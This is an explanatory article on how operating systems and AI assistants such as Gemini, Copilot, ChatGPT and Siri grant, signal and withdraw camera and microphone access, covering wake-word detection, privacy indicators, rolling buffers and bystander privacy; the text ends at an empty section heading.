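# Permission design for always-present local assistants with camera and microphone access

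## Sensor permissions and assistants that are always present

An always-present assistant is an AI system on a phone, computer, speaker or wearable that can hear or see its surroundings without anyone opening it first. Some wait for a trigger, such as a spoken phrase, while others process nearby sound or images continuously. Smart speakers made these assistants familiar in the 2010s, and they have since spread to wearables. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) lists smart glasses from Meta and Google, a note-taking feature for the Apple Watch, Amazon's Bee devices, and pendants and rings from dozens of other companies.

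An always-present assistant needs a microphone, a camera or both. Phones and computers control these through sensor permissions, the operating system's rules on whether a piece of software may use the camera or microphone. Permission design is the broader work of letting people grant access, showing them when software is using it, and letting them withdraw it. Designers developed the usual methods for apps that a person opens, uses and closes, so it helps to start with an ordinary app.

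### An ordinary case: the video call

Google tells users of Google Meet, its video-call service, that they must allow camera access when they join their first meeting. On an iPhone or a Mac, an alert appears before an app can use the camera for the first time. It shows the developer's explanation of why the app needs the camera, with one button to agree and one to refuse. The system saves the answer and does not show the alert again, according to Apple's *Requesting authorization to capture and save media*. Android offers a finer choice. According to Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone*, a person may allow the camera only while using the app, have the app ask every time, or refuse.

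Requests like these are runtime permissions, which appear while the software is running, usually when it first needs the sensor. The timing helps users see why the software is asking for access. Someone who has just pressed "join" in a video-call app can guess why it needs the camera.

During the call, an indicator (a light, an on-screen mark or a sound) shows that a sensor is in use. On an iPhone, a green dot means that the camera is in use, with or without the microphone, and an orange dot means that only the microphone is, as Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar* explains. Android 12 and later versions show an icon in the status bar. Google's developer guide *Explain access to more sensitive information* also describes the Privacy Dashboard, a timeline on supported phones of which apps used each sensor and when. The caller hardly needs any of this, because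 they can already see their own face on the screen.

Hanging up ends the use of the camera but leaves the permission in place. To withdraw the permission, the caller has to switch it off for that app in the settings. Many Android phones also have separate switches that turn off camera and microphone access for the whole device, so that every app receives a blank picture or silence.

### When the software never closes

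Saving the answer to a permission request does little harm in a call app, because each call still begins with a deliberate act. A background assistant may not require one, so a single tap during set-up can cover months of sensing, and the person who tapped may have forgotten it by the second week. The obvious remedy is per-session consent, which covers one period of use and expires when that period ends. Android's "ask every time" setting is close to this, but the prompt appears when someone opens the app, and people don't need to open an assistant that is always running.

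The campaign group Privacy International expects commercial pressure to make this worse. Its *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* argues that assistants differ from apps in the level of access they constantly require, and that developers who sell automation will be tempted to remove friction, meaning the user's consent, involvement and knowledge. The group adds that an operating system can restrict an outside developer, but that this check weakens when the same company makes both the system and the assistant. This is a forecast, but the incentive is easy to see, and Apple, Google and Microsoft each make both an operating system and an assistant.

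A long-lived grant also leaves open how the assistant will use what it captures. A video-call app with camera access uses the picture for the call, but an assistant can use the same picture for almost anything, such as naming a face, reading a letter on the table, or guessing at someone's health. *PerceptFence* (2026), a proposal for filtering what screen-sharing assistants receive, points out that permissions control access to the capture interface but not what happens to the content afterwards. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise holds that permission to collect an image makes sense only in relation to its intended use.

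It is also hard to know when an assistant that runs all day starts and stops sensing, because it lacks the clear beginning and end that everyone in a call can perceive. *The Pen* (2026), which presents an ear-worn assistant for short episodes of help, draws on earlier studies of camera-equipped wearables in which unclear recording boundaries undermined trust and social comfort, both for wearers and for the people around them. The problem is harder when no screen is visible, since a green dot in a phone's status bar doesn't help when the phone is in a pocket, and a speaker without a screen has nowhere to show one.

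Withdrawing a camera or microphone permission stops new sensing, but the assistant may already have built up a picture of its owner from months of earlier sensing. Privacy International asks, "does the assistant simply forget?" The permission switch doesn't specify whether the assistant keeps or deletes what it has learned.

The hardest change concerns bystanders, people who are sensed by a device that someone else owns or controls and who never agreed to it. Video calls have bystanders too, such as a flatmate who walks behind the caller, but the exposure is short and the laptop is in plain view. With an always-present device, a dinner guest may be in range all evening. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), which tests ways for bystanders to signal their wishes to a nearby camera, describes an "agency gap" in which most privacy controls need the device's owner to act on the bystander's behalf. *Mind the Gap*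 (2026), a study of camera glasses, contrasts consent to web cookies, which is discrete and individual, with privacy around camera glasses, which depends on the situation and keeps shifting as people exchange information. Better prompts might fix forgotten or vague grants, but they cannot solve this problem because they go to the device's owner rather than the bystander.

### Three modes of sensing

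People often call all such devices "always on" or "always listening", which obscures the differences between them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2016), a think tank, made the same criticism and proposed three categories for devices with microphones: manually activated, speech activated, and always on. It reserved the last for devices designed to transmit data constantly, such as home security cameras. That scheme now fits badly because some new products process everything within range but transmit very little. It is more useful to ask what the sensor is doing and for what purpose.

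A wake word is a phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", that a device listens for before it starts handling a request. A Google speaker spends most of its day in standby. Google says that in standby the speaker processes short snippets of audio to detect the phrase and sends nothing people say to Google's servers. When it detects the phrase, a status indicator shows that the assistant is active, and the speaker sends the request to Google. A similar noise can activate the assistant by mistake, which is called a false activation. A switch on the speaker mutes the microphone and stops the snippet processing.

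In a **bounded camera or voice session**, a person starts the session and later ends it. For example, someone points a phone's camera at a leaking tap, talks through the repair with an assistant, and closes the session. The sensors may take in far more than they would in standby, but this mode is the easiest to design for because it is structured like a video call. The system can ask for permission at the start, show an indicator during the session, and let access lapse at the end.

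In **ambient capture**, a device continuously processes nearby sound or images without a separate request each time. HomeView, a smart display that Apple released in November 2026, recognises up to six enrolled members of a household by face and voice as they come near. A planned Apple Watch feature that summarises the day's conversations is another example. In *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, Malkin, Egelman and Wagner expected voice assistants to go beyond wake words to continuous listening, and warned that users would need some way to limit it.

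There is no sharp boundary between the two modes. Detecting a wake word requires continuous processing of sound, though for a very narrow purpose, and Apple's engineers treat the two as closely related. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length from an Apple post, which says that the protections Apple built for ambient sensing also strengthen "Hey Siri" detection.

A single device can also switch between modes, as Apple's HomeView does. Qureshi (2026) explains in *How Apple’s HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private* that if the device's light stayed on all day while it watched for familiar faces, users could never tell background sensing from active recording. Apple therefore separates the two. In ambient mode, the sensor data stays inside a secure exclave, an isolated part of the chip outside the main operating system's control, and only specific metadata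 leaves it, such as the fact that the device recognised an enrolled person. In active mode, such as during a video call, the full data can reach the main operating system and an indicator must be on, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*. The reasoning is sound, but because the indicator now marks the release of full sensor data, people in the room can no longer assume that the camera is idle when the light is off.

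### The rolling buffer

Some devices can act on words spoken before anyone made a request. They do this with a rolling buffer, a short stretch of recent audio or video that new data continuously overwrites. A remark in a 15-second buffer is gone after about 15 seconds unless something copies it first. Apple's planned Live Rewind feature, which shows the wearer of a watch the last 15 seconds of speech as text, works this way. Apple writes in its privacy paper, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that new audio replaces the old, "so audio doesn’t accumulate".

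The buffer limits what a thief or a court could obtain as sound, but it leaves two gaps. The device decides whether to keep something after sensing it, so any chime or light that signals the decision comes after people nearby have already spoken. This is a good reason to count buffering devices as always on, as the Future of Privacy Forum does. The buffer also limits only the raw data. Software that transcribes speech as it passes through can build up a day's worth of notes, even if the buffer never holds more than a few seconds.

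### "Listening" and "recording"

Much of the public argument about these products comes from using one word for four separate steps. *Sensing* is the microphone or camera picking up a signal. *Processing* is software extracting information from the signal, perhaps only whether it contains a wake word. *Storing* is keeping the signal, or data derived from it, after processing. *Sending* is passing the signal or derived data to another party, which may be the maker's servers, other people, or the rest of the software on the same device. The table sorts five cases by these steps, based on Google's and Apple's descriptions of their own products and Pogorelec's account of HomeView.

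| Case | Sensing | Processing | Storing | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google speaker in standby | Microphone on | Device checks snippets for the wake word | Snippets, for as long as the check takes | Nothing to Google |
| The same speaker after "Hey Google" | Microphone on | Google's servers handle the request | Depends on account settings | The request, to Google |
| Video call | Camera and microphone on | App encodes picture and sound | Nothing, unless somebody records | Picture and sound, to the other callers |
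| HomeView in ambient mode | Camera and microphone on | Secure exclave looks for enrolled faces and voices | No raw audio or video after processing | Metadata, to the main operating system |
| Apple Watch conversation summaries | Microphone on | Phone transcribes and condenses; servers summarise | Text summaries, no audio | Condensed text, to Apple's servers |

The sensing column barely varies, which is why "it's always listening" is true of nearly everything and settles so little.

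In the dispute over Apple's watch features, the two sides use "recording" to mean different things. Apple says, "Audio is not recorded or stored." Whittaker (2026) reports that assurance in *Watch what you say*, but calls the features "always-listening" and complains that Apple has not explained how people can opt out of its customers' "recordings". Apple means that no audio file exists, while Whittaker means that a device takes in a conversation and some of its content is kept. Both can be right, since they are talking about different steps. The choice of word can also matter legally, because some American states require every party's consent before anyone records a conversation.

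### What "local" settles

"Local" means that processing happens on the device rather than on a company's servers. This limits who receives the data, which is a substantial benefit because audio that never leaves a smart speaker cannot leak from the maker's data centre.

Often only part of a product is local. Processing for the watch summaries in the table starts on the wearer's own devices and finishes on Apple's servers. Companies can also remove local processing after purchase. Privacy International recounts how Amazon withdrew an option that had let owners stop Echo speakers from sending data to the company because, Amazon said, new AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. Data that stays on a device can still be at risk. In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows tool that took a picture of the screen every few seconds, and promised that the pictures would stay on the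 computer. Security experts objected that malicious code, other apps and other users of the machine might reach them there. Apple's exclaves partly address that objection by keeping raw sensor data even from the device's own operating system.

Local processing is a good answer to the question of who gets the data, but it does not settle whether people agreed to the sensing or noticed it. For example, a hallway display might compare a visitor's face with those of the household, find no match and discard the image. No company receives anything, but the camera has still inspected the visitor without asking, and perhaps without the visitor knowing. For a single hallway, it is persuasive to argue that this does the visitor no harm because the image is discarded instantly. Klosowski, an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, considers the combined effect of many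 such devices. In an interview with Whittaker, Klosowski said that Apple's approach largely protects its customers' data and does little for anyone else, and saw a risk that being documented becomes normal.

### Which evidence answers which question

Manufacturers' technical documents are the best source on what a system is designed to do, including when it asks for permission, what an indicator means, and which data may leave the device. They cannot prove that the product as sold behaves that way. Security analysis tests the design against an adversary and can establish, for example, whether software can run a camera while its indicator light is off. It shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often anyone carries it out.

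Laboratory experiments can test whether people see an indicator at all by varying one feature of a light and holding the rest steady, but the setting is artificial. Observing devices in use provides evidence a laboratory cannot, such as how often speakers wake by mistake in ordinary rooms and what they then send. Surveys and interviews record what people believe about sensing and what they say they would accept, though stated wishes poorly predict what the same people do when a prompt interrupts them. Trials of alternative designs test whether a different prompt, signal or switch would work better than the present one. Most such trials use prototypes over short periods, so they provide the weakest evidence about months of continuous use, which is what sets these assistants apart.

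## How operating systems grant and withdraw camera and microphone access

On Android, iOS, macOS and Windows, the operating system normally controls an app's access to the camera and microphone. The developer declares that the app may need them, and the system asks the user for permission, stores the answer, and checks it when the app tries to use either sensor. The systems differ in the answers they offer, how long an answer lasts, and how much software the rules cover. An assistant from an outside developer goes through this procedure like any other app, while assistants that ship with the system have special status.

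### Android's move from installation to first use

Before Android 6, released in 2015, users granted an app's permissions when they installed it. They had to accept every permission on the app's list or go without the app, which a CodePath guide for Android developers calls an "all or nothing approach", and they could not withdraw individual permissions later. They also had to decide before using the app, so they could not weigh the request against a feature they had tried.

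Android 6 moved the sensitive permissions to the moment of use. The system still grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation, as Google's *Permissions on Android* explains, but the camera and microphone belong to the runtime group, which Google also labels "dangerous". Google's *Request runtime permissions* sets out the procedure for developers. For an assistant that someone has just installed on a recent phone, it runs roughly like this:

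1. The developer has listed the microphone permission in the manifest, a file packaged with the app. For a runtime permission, the listing grants nothing by itself.
2. The owner taps the assistant's microphone button. The app checks whether it already has permission, and finds that it doesn't.
3. The app may show a screen of its own explaining why it needs the microphone. Google recommends this because the system's dialog names the permission without giving a reason, and developers cannot change the dialog.
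4. The system shows the dialog, which has three buttons: allow while using the app, allow only this time, or refuse.
5. The system records the answer for that app and that permission. After one refusal the app may ask again. After a second, the system stops showing the dialog for as long as the app stays installed.
6. Google tells developers to check the permission again before every operation that needs it, since the owner may have changed the answer.

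Android makes the final permission check itself, so enforcement doesn't depend on the app's developer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, the system checks each time an app requests sensor data. If the app has permission, the system records the use in a log called app ops, and the app receives the data. The system also uses this log to show the on-screen indicators.

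"Only this time" arrived with Android 11 in 2020. The name suggests a single use, and CommonsWare's *Permission Permutations*, a chapter for developers about that release, complained that the documentation was vague about how long such a grant lasts. Google's current rules are clearer. The app has access while it is visible and for "a short period of time" after the user leaves it. But if the app starts a foreground service while it is on screen, access continues until that service stops. (A foreground service is a task that keeps running after the app leaves the screen, with a persistent notification to tell the user so.)

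Under the rules as written, an always-present assistant could start a foreground service in the morning and use this exception to keep microphone access until evening on a grant marked "only this time". That grant is the closest any of the four systems comes to per-session consent, but the session lasts until the developer's software ends it or the owner intervenes.

Phones may not always behave as the official rules describe. The blog post *Understanding Android's One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025) reports one-time access that didn't match the official description. This is one person's observation, so it is weak evidence of a general fault. Only testing on real phones could show whether there is one.

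In 2021, Android 12 added the Privacy Dashboard and device-wide camera and microphone switches. By then, Android had replaced a single irreversible decision with controls that people can revisit. At every step, though, the design relied on someone opening the app or looking at the settings.

### A yes or no on the iPhone and the Mac

Apple's *Requesting authorization to capture and save media* covers both iOS and macOS. Apple's alert gives the user only two choices, to allow access or refuse it. The developer must include a sentence in the app's information file explaining why the app needs the sensor. If the sentence is missing, the system shuts the app down when it tries to use the camera. At each later use, the app checks whether access is undecided, allowed, refused, or restricted by someone else, such as a parent or employer.

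Putting the reason for requesting access inside the permission alert is better than leaving it to an optional earlier screen, because everyone who agrees at least has the reason in front of them. It is still only the developer's account, and agreeing to a specific reason, such as "identify plants in your garden", gives the app the same camera access as agreeing to a vaguer one.

A refusal is also harder to reverse than on Android. The system never shows the alert again, so the app can only ask the user to change the permission in settings. This protects people from repeated requests, but access granted in haste lasts just as long as a refusal.

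macOS keeps the answers in a database that belongs to its privacy system, TCC (short for Transparency, Consent and Control). The rule applies to programs from the web as well as those from Apple's store. Windows has taken much longer to get there.

### Windows and the programs outside the rules

Windows has long treated two kinds of software differently. Microsoft's *Manage app permissions for a camera in Windows* describes three levels of control for apps in the newer packaged format, which the company's help pages call Microsoft Store apps. A switch for the whole device determines whether anyone can use the camera with apps, and changing it may require an administrator. Below that, each user has a switch for apps in general, then one for each app.

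A packaged Windows app should check its access before starting the camera. If the user has blocked access, the system returns an "access denied" error. Microsoft's *Handle the Windows camera privacy setting* recommends that the app then direct the user to the settings page, where they can reverse the decision. But Google tells its developers not to link to the settings to change a user's mind. Google's rule is better for an assistant designed to use the microphone all day.

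Windows has controlled traditional desktop programs, such as web browsers and Microsoft Teams, much more loosely. Since a 2019 version of Windows 10, a single switch has covered all of them. A user could not use the Windows settings to allow microphone access for a desktop video-call program but block it for a newly installed desktop assistant.

Microsoft's *Windows camera, microphone, and privacy* says the shared switch gives only "limited control" over desktop programs that reach the sensors by "supported methods", and that some programs may still get access when it is off. Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy* explains that a program can install a driver, which is low-level software that communicates directly with the hardware and can bypass the Windows controls. For fuller protection, Microsoft suggests disabling or disconnecting the camera or microphone.

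In February 2026 Microsoft promised to change this with prompts "just like on your smartphone" when apps try to use files, the camera or the microphone (*Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, 2026). It also said AI agents would have to meet higher standards of transparency. The work reached testers in August. In *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026), Windows Latest reports trying an experimental build with two browsers, Edge and Brave. Each browser had its own switches instead of the shared one, and a dialog appeared in the centre of the screen when a desktop program first tried to use a sensor. By 30 October the controls had reached the Beta channel, a later stage of public testing, according to Huculak's *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (2026).

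Microsoft's September post on its Windows IT Pro Blog, *You now have more control over camera, microphone, and location*, says that programs which already had access will keep it and only newly installed ones will ask. This avoids breaking video calls across a billion computers, but an assistant already on the machine can inherit access from the old shared switch without its owner ever being asked about that assistant.

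Windows Latest reports that Rafael Rivera, a Windows researcher, questioned the value of the new distinction between signed and unsigned programs (those with and without a verified publisher) if the permission check still runs inside the program's own process and Windows stores the answer in the current user's part of the registry, its settings database. A hostile program might interfere with the check or edit the stored answer, since the user's programs can write to that part of the registry. The device-wide choice looks better protected. The tutorial *Enable or Disable Apps Access to Camera in Windows 11* places it in the machine-wide part of the registry, which only an administrator can change.

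If Rivera is right about the checks, the new controls will restrain honest software but do little against spyware. They would still be worthwhile for assistants, because people mostly worry that a well-known company's assistant will use the access it has, not that it will break in.

The table compares the systems, with the two kinds of Windows software apart.

| System | Answers offered at first use | Use in the background | Ways to withdraw access |
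|---|---|---|---|
| Android | While using the app, only this time, or refuse | Through a foreground service, with a notification | Each app; device-wide switches; automatic reset of unused apps |
| iOS | Allow or refuse | Camera generally stops; microphone can continue if the app has declared background audio | Each app |
| macOS | Allow or refuse | No separate question | Each app |
| Windows, packaged apps | Allow or refuse | No separate camera or microphone question | Whole device; all apps; each app |
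| Windows, desktop programs | Traditionally none; allow or refuse in the 2026 test builds | No separate question | Whole device; one shared switch, or each program in the test builds |

### One grant for everything the app does

All these systems record whether an app may use a sensor, but not for what purpose. If the maker of a recipe-reading assistant later adds face recognition, the existing camera permission covers that too, so the change does not trigger a new permission request.

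The grant also covers the app's libraries, which are ready-made code written by someone other than the developer. Google reminds developers that an app inherits the permission requirements of every library it includes. An advertising or analytics library inside an assistant runs under the assistant's name and permissions, and the permission dialog doesn't mention the library.

Sometimes the program to which the system grants access is not the product the user has in mind. On its camera and microphone privacy page, Microsoft gives the example of Cortana, its former assistant, which appeared in the microphone list as "Speech Runtime Executable" because it used the microphone through a Windows component. Huculak warns that some programs in the new list will also have unexpected names, because they rely on shared components or run inside a browser. A user trying to switch off an assistant could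 easily miss its entry.

Browsers can control access by site. In Microsoft Edge, an assistant on a website needs two permissions, one from Windows to the browser and one from the browser to the site. A user can block the site and still make video calls on other sites. The site permission identifies who will receive the sound but doesn't specify what it will be used for.

Operating systems already offer a narrower form of access for photographs. An Android app can get a picture without camera permission, and a Windows app can do something similar by opening the system's Camera app, which returns nothing until the user presses the capture button. The requesting app receives only that picture and never controls the camera. This would suit an assistant that needs to see a label or a letter, but it cannot support one designed to notice things unprompted.

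Google extended this approach to other data in Android 17, its 2026 release. Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026) describes a button that lets an app request the phone's location for one specific action, such as finding a nearby café. In Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?*, Matthew McCullough, a product manager for Android, says the release continues a shift from broad, permanent permissions towards "temporary, session-based access", and gives contacts, precise location and media files as examples. His examples do not include cameras and microphones, which are harder to handle this way because a contact list can be cut down to one entry before the app receives it, whereas a microphone picks up whatever people nearby say.

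### What counts as using an app

Despite its name, Android's "While using the app" permission lets an app listen in the background if it has a foreground service, because the system treats the app as still in use even when the phone is in the owner's pocket. Apps sitting idle in the background have had no access to the camera or microphone since Android 9.

An operating system can also require a separate permission for background access, as Android does for location. Apps have had to declare and request this permission since Android 10. Before that, an app that received location access in the foreground got it in the background automatically. Google decided, in effect, that people who share their location with an app while using it have not also agreed to share it in the background.

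There is no equivalent question for the microphone. This is arguably the stricter arrangement, since no ordinary app can get an "always" grant and any app that listens in the background has to show a notification. But a notification appears only after the fact, and people may have a dozen others. An assistant's owner may never be asked directly whether it may listen when they aren't using it. A separate dialog for this question seems worthwhile when the software is built to listen at those times.

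iOS is stricter about the camera, which an app generally loses when it leaves the screen. The microphone can stay on if the developer has declared that the app handles audio in the background, a rule that serves voice recorders and internet calls and would serve a listening assistant just as well. On macOS and Windows the distinction hardly exists for desktop programs. A program with access can use it behind other windows, which is reasonable for a video call and means that a desktop assistant needs nothing beyond its first grant.

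### Taking access back

The most direct way to withdraw access is to switch off the permission for a single app. On Android, this takes effect at once because the system ends the app's running process, including any foreground service, when the user revokes a permission. The same applies to a one-time grant, so an assistant that has been listening for hours stops when the user changes the setting. The user has to remember that the grant exists, but the Privacy Dashboard can help with that.

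Android's device-wide switches, by contrast, leave each app's own permission in place, so turning a switch back on restores access to every app that had it. This makes the switches better suited to protecting a private conversation than to getting rid of an assistant. According to Google, if someone opens an app that needs the microphone while the switch is off, the system reminds them that it is off. While the microphone is off, the system also limits how often apps can read the motion sensors, presumably because sensitive ones can pick up the vibrations of speech.

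Windows also has a device-wide camera switch. Windows Hello, the feature that signs people in by recognising their face, can use the camera even when camera access is off. Microsoft documents this narrow exception, but anyone who takes "off" literally would wrongly assume that nothing can use the camera.

Android can also withdraw permissions automatically. From Android 11, it resets the runtime permissions of an app that nobody has used for "a few months". Google (2021) announced that the feature would reach billions more devices from that December. A Google spokesperson told The Register (2021) that the company kept the period vague so that developers couldn't game a known limit. Android 12 added hibernation, which also stops the unused app and clears its temporary files. The system notifies the user, and developers whose apps work mainly in the background can ask the user for an exemption.

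Permission expiry works on abandoned apps, but it probably won't catch an assistant's forgotten grant. Google's *App hibernation* explains that an app can count as used without a person doing anything. It is enough for the system or another app to connect to one of the app's services, as happens with keyboards and password managers. An assistant that the system keeps connected in the background would therefore count as in use however long its owner had ignored it, even though the grants that most need review are those held by software that runs constantly.

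Since Android 13, an app can also give up access voluntarily by asking the system to remove a permission it no longer needs. The system does this only after all the app's processes have ended, and it usually waits until the app has spent a long time in the background. The feature is useful, but slow for an assistant that stays active.

None of these controls affects data that the software has already collected. Even hibernation deletes only cached files, and someone who wants copies removed from a company's servers has to use the company's account page or send it a deletion request.

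## How assistants on phones and computers wait for a wake word and share the camera

On Android, the phone's main assistant can listen in the background without the foreground service that an ordinary app needs. The owner chooses one assistant for that role, and Android keeps that assistant's core service running at all times so it can wait for a wake word, as Android Developers' *VoiceInteractionService* explains.

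That assistant also has permissions its owner never sees. To start the detector, it needs both the normal microphone permission and CAPTURE_AUDIO_HOTWORD ("hotword" is Android's term for a wake word), according to the copy of Android's code published by e Foundation, which develops another version of the system. Android reserves the second permission for privileged software and never shows a dialog asking the user to grant it.

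Copilot is less closely integrated with Windows, even though Microsoft makes both. Microsoft says the wake word, "Hey Copilot", is off by default and works only while the Copilot app is running. Apple integrated its assistant most closely, building Siri's wake word detector into the phone's hardware.

### From sound to request

Apple's *Hey Siri*, an engineering account from 2017, describes the detector in detail. The microphone produces 16,000 samples a second, which the phone converts into frames that each describe about a hundredth of a second of sound. A small neural network takes about twenty frames at a time and estimates which speech sound they contain. It has only about twenty classes to choose from: the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and one large class for all other speech. The detector then checks whether the pieces came in the right order by keeping a running score for each position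 in the phrase:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

F(i, t) is the score for having reached sound i at time t, and q(i, t) is the network's score for that sound at that time. The term s(i) adjusts the score for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) adjusts it for moving on from the previous one. The detector uses whichever option scores higher, so it can match both a clipped "Siri" and a drawn-out one. If the score for the final sound of the wake phrase passes a threshold, the phone has a possible match.

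A wake-word network like this cannot transcribe a dinner conversation, because it puts nearly every word into the same class. This is a stronger limit on what standby can reveal than a promise not to listen.

On an iPhone, the small wake-word network runs on a low-power processor that stays on while the main processor sleeps. On the Apple Watch of that time, the detector ran only after the wearer raised a wrist. Apple did this to save the battery, and it also reduced how long the watch listened.

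A device recognises the wake word only after it has been spoken, so it has to keep recent sound in a rolling buffer. Copilot keeps ten seconds in memory. Microsoft says it never records or stores the buffer and sends audio only from the moment of detection. Android's low-power detector mostly passes on an event rather than sound. Higher-level software can then open an audio stream covering the time around the event, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Sound Trigger*.

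A small network makes mistakes, so a larger one checks its detections. In Apple's early design, the small network had five layers of 32 units, and the larger one, on the main processor, had five layers of 192. The phone also compared the voice with five phrases the owner had spoken during set-up. Apple later described an additional test of the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was addressing Siri.

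Android checks possible wake words in a separate program, the HotwordDetectionService, which confirms or rejects the phrase. *Add support for wearable hotword*, a change to Android's code by Chan, describes how this works with a connected wearable. The wearable reports a possible wake word, the service on the phone checks it, and the assistant receives the audio only if the check succeeds. Other apps can't connect to the service because, according to a comment in AICP's copy of the code, it must require a special permission from anything that tries. The service therefore controls whether audio from the microphone reaches the part of the assistant that communicates with its maker's servers.

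After the check, the assistant activates and hands the request to a larger model. In 2017, Apple's servers then checked the opening words again and, if the person had really said something like "Hey Seriously", signaled the phone to go back to sleep. By then the recording had already reached Apple. Apple now describes voice-trigger systems as running entirely on the device, so this check no longer requires sending a recording to Apple, though false activations still happen (a later section gives the rates).

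Copilot sends the user's request to Microsoft's voice service. Siri may answer on the phone or pass the request to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers that process requests without keeping them. Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple announced in June, uses both the phone and these servers (Apple, 2026). Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Private Cloud Compute now extends to outside cloud companies, including Google, and quotes an Apple executive saying that Apple devices connect only to software Apple has signed.

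Apple users can check part of this by exporting a report of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute. Android's Privacy Dashboard has no comparable record of what left the phone.

### What the indicator shows during the wait

Android and Windows handle the waiting period in opposite ways. Android logs wake-word listening as a separate operation that "doesn't incur the privacy indicator", according to a code comment in e Foundation's *Allow only HotwordDetectionService to note OP_RECORD_AUDIO_HOTWORD*. The microphone icon therefore stays off during the wait and appears once the assistant starts recording normally. According to the same comment, a setting on each device determines whether only the checking service may use this silent operation. This is a weak point because the restriction can differ between phones.

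Windows shows the microphone-in-use icon whenever "Hey Copilot" is on and the app is running, both while Copilot waits for the wake word and during a conversation. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) advises users to tell the two apart by looking for the Copilot Voice interface, which appears only during a conversation.

Apple's two accounts of the Siri detector don't mention an indicator that shows while the device waits for the wake word. The iPhone probably shows none, like Android, for the same reason that HomeView's light stays off in ambient mode, but this is an inference from the design.

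The Windows icon is more literal than Android's, since the microphone is on. Android's is more useful to people who want to know whether the device is passing on what they say. Separate signs for waiting and recording would serve both purposes, but neither system has them.

### Four ways to show an assistant something

Voice features need wake-word detection because people start them without touching the device, but people start the main assistants' camera features by hand, usually during a voice conversation. The table gives the rules on phones in late 2026, taken from the makers' own pages except where the text below names another source.

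| Assistant | Who starts the camera | What is on screen | What ends camera use | Locked screen or change of app | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | User taps Camera in a voice chat | Live screen; a notification if the chat moves to the background | Tapping Camera again, holding or ending the chat | Camera stops in both cases; voice can continue | Transcript |
| Microsoft Copilot | User taps the camera or share button in a voice chat | Voice and camera controls | Tapping the camera icon or X | Microsoft's help pages give no rule | Transcript; session data for up to 47 hours |
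| ChatGPT, Advanced voice | User taps the camera button in a voice conversation | Voice and camera controls | Tapping the button again, or ending the conversation | Voice can continue; OpenAI gives no rule for the camera | Transcript; audio and video clips for 30 days |
| Siri mode in Camera | User taps the shutter | Camera view, then Siri's answer | Each tap takes one picture | No live video to continue | Conversation and picture |

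Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* has the most exact rules. If the screen locks or the user leaves the app, the camera turns off and stays off until the user turns it on again. If the user puts the chat on hold, the camera turns back on automatically when the chat resumes. The mute button needs more care because it turns off the microphone while the video continues.

Microsoft says Copilot's camera feature, Vision, "stays on until you end the Vision session". According to a newer Microsoft page, stopping the camera doesn't end the voice chat. Copilot also doesn't reuse camera input from earlier chats. The signs that Vision is on are clearer on a Windows computer, where an outline surrounds whatever the user is sharing and a floating toolbar has a stop button.

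Microsoft says that it stores no audio from "Hey Copilot" chats, but it told workplace administrators that it deletes audio and video after 48 hours, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The two statements may describe different features, or Microsoft may count temporary copies as storage in only one of them.

ChatGPT's row will soon be out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* offers live video only in the older Advanced mode, which the company will retire on 11 December 2026. Its replacement, Live, accepts still pictures but has no video or screen sharing. When OpenAI launched Live in July, it said it was working to add both "soon" (announcement reposted in *OpenAI News*), but the help page still listed neither at the end of November.

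Siri uses a single picture rather than a continuous camera stream. According to MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27*, the user swipes to Siri mode in the Camera app, takes a photograph and can then ask follow-up questions. The conversation and the picture are saved in the Siri app, according to YugaTech, and Apple syncs the app's conversation history across the owner's devices.

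### A medicine label on the kitchen table

Someone might show the assistant the label on a box of tablets, ask how many to take, and put the phone on the kitchen table without ending the session.

If someone sets down a phone while sharing its camera with Gemini, the camera keeps running, probably pointed at the ceiling, until the screen locks. If the owner has allowed Gemini on the lock screen, the voice chat continues after the display goes dark, and the owner can end it only from a notification. Otherwise, locking the phone puts the chat on hold.

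Copilot is harder to predict. Microsoft's instructions give no time limit for Copilot Vision, although the phone's operating system may cut off the camera when the app leaves the screen, as iOS generally does. In "Hey Copilot" chats on Windows, Copilot warns the user after 30 seconds without speech and ends the chat 30 seconds later. This is a good design, but background noise can keep the chat open, as Microsoft acknowledges.

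In ChatGPT, a voice conversation can continue while the phone is locked if the owner has allowed background conversations. Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT Voice Mode* reports that this setting is off by default, though OpenAI's page gives no default. A forgotten conversation ends when it reaches the maximum session length or uses up the user's allowance. OpenAI's page doesn't specify the maximum length, but the allowance for a Plus subscriber using Live is three hours in any 24. OpenAI warns that Live may respond when people are speaking to one another.

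Siri's design is the safest of the four against accidentally leaving video running, because it stops using the camera once the user has taken the picture. Ending a session promptly limits what the assistant senses after the question, but it doesn't delete the images used to answer it. The picture of the label, perhaps with the patient's name on it, is still in the Siri app the next week, and ChatGPT keeps its clip of the same label for 30 days.

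A forgotten microphone exposes more than a forgotten camera, because the camera of a phone on a table captures very little while its microphone picks up the whole room. Yet Google's rules are stricter for the camera than for the voice chat. People who notice that the video has stopped may reasonably assume that the session has ended too.

### Renewed choice or standing access

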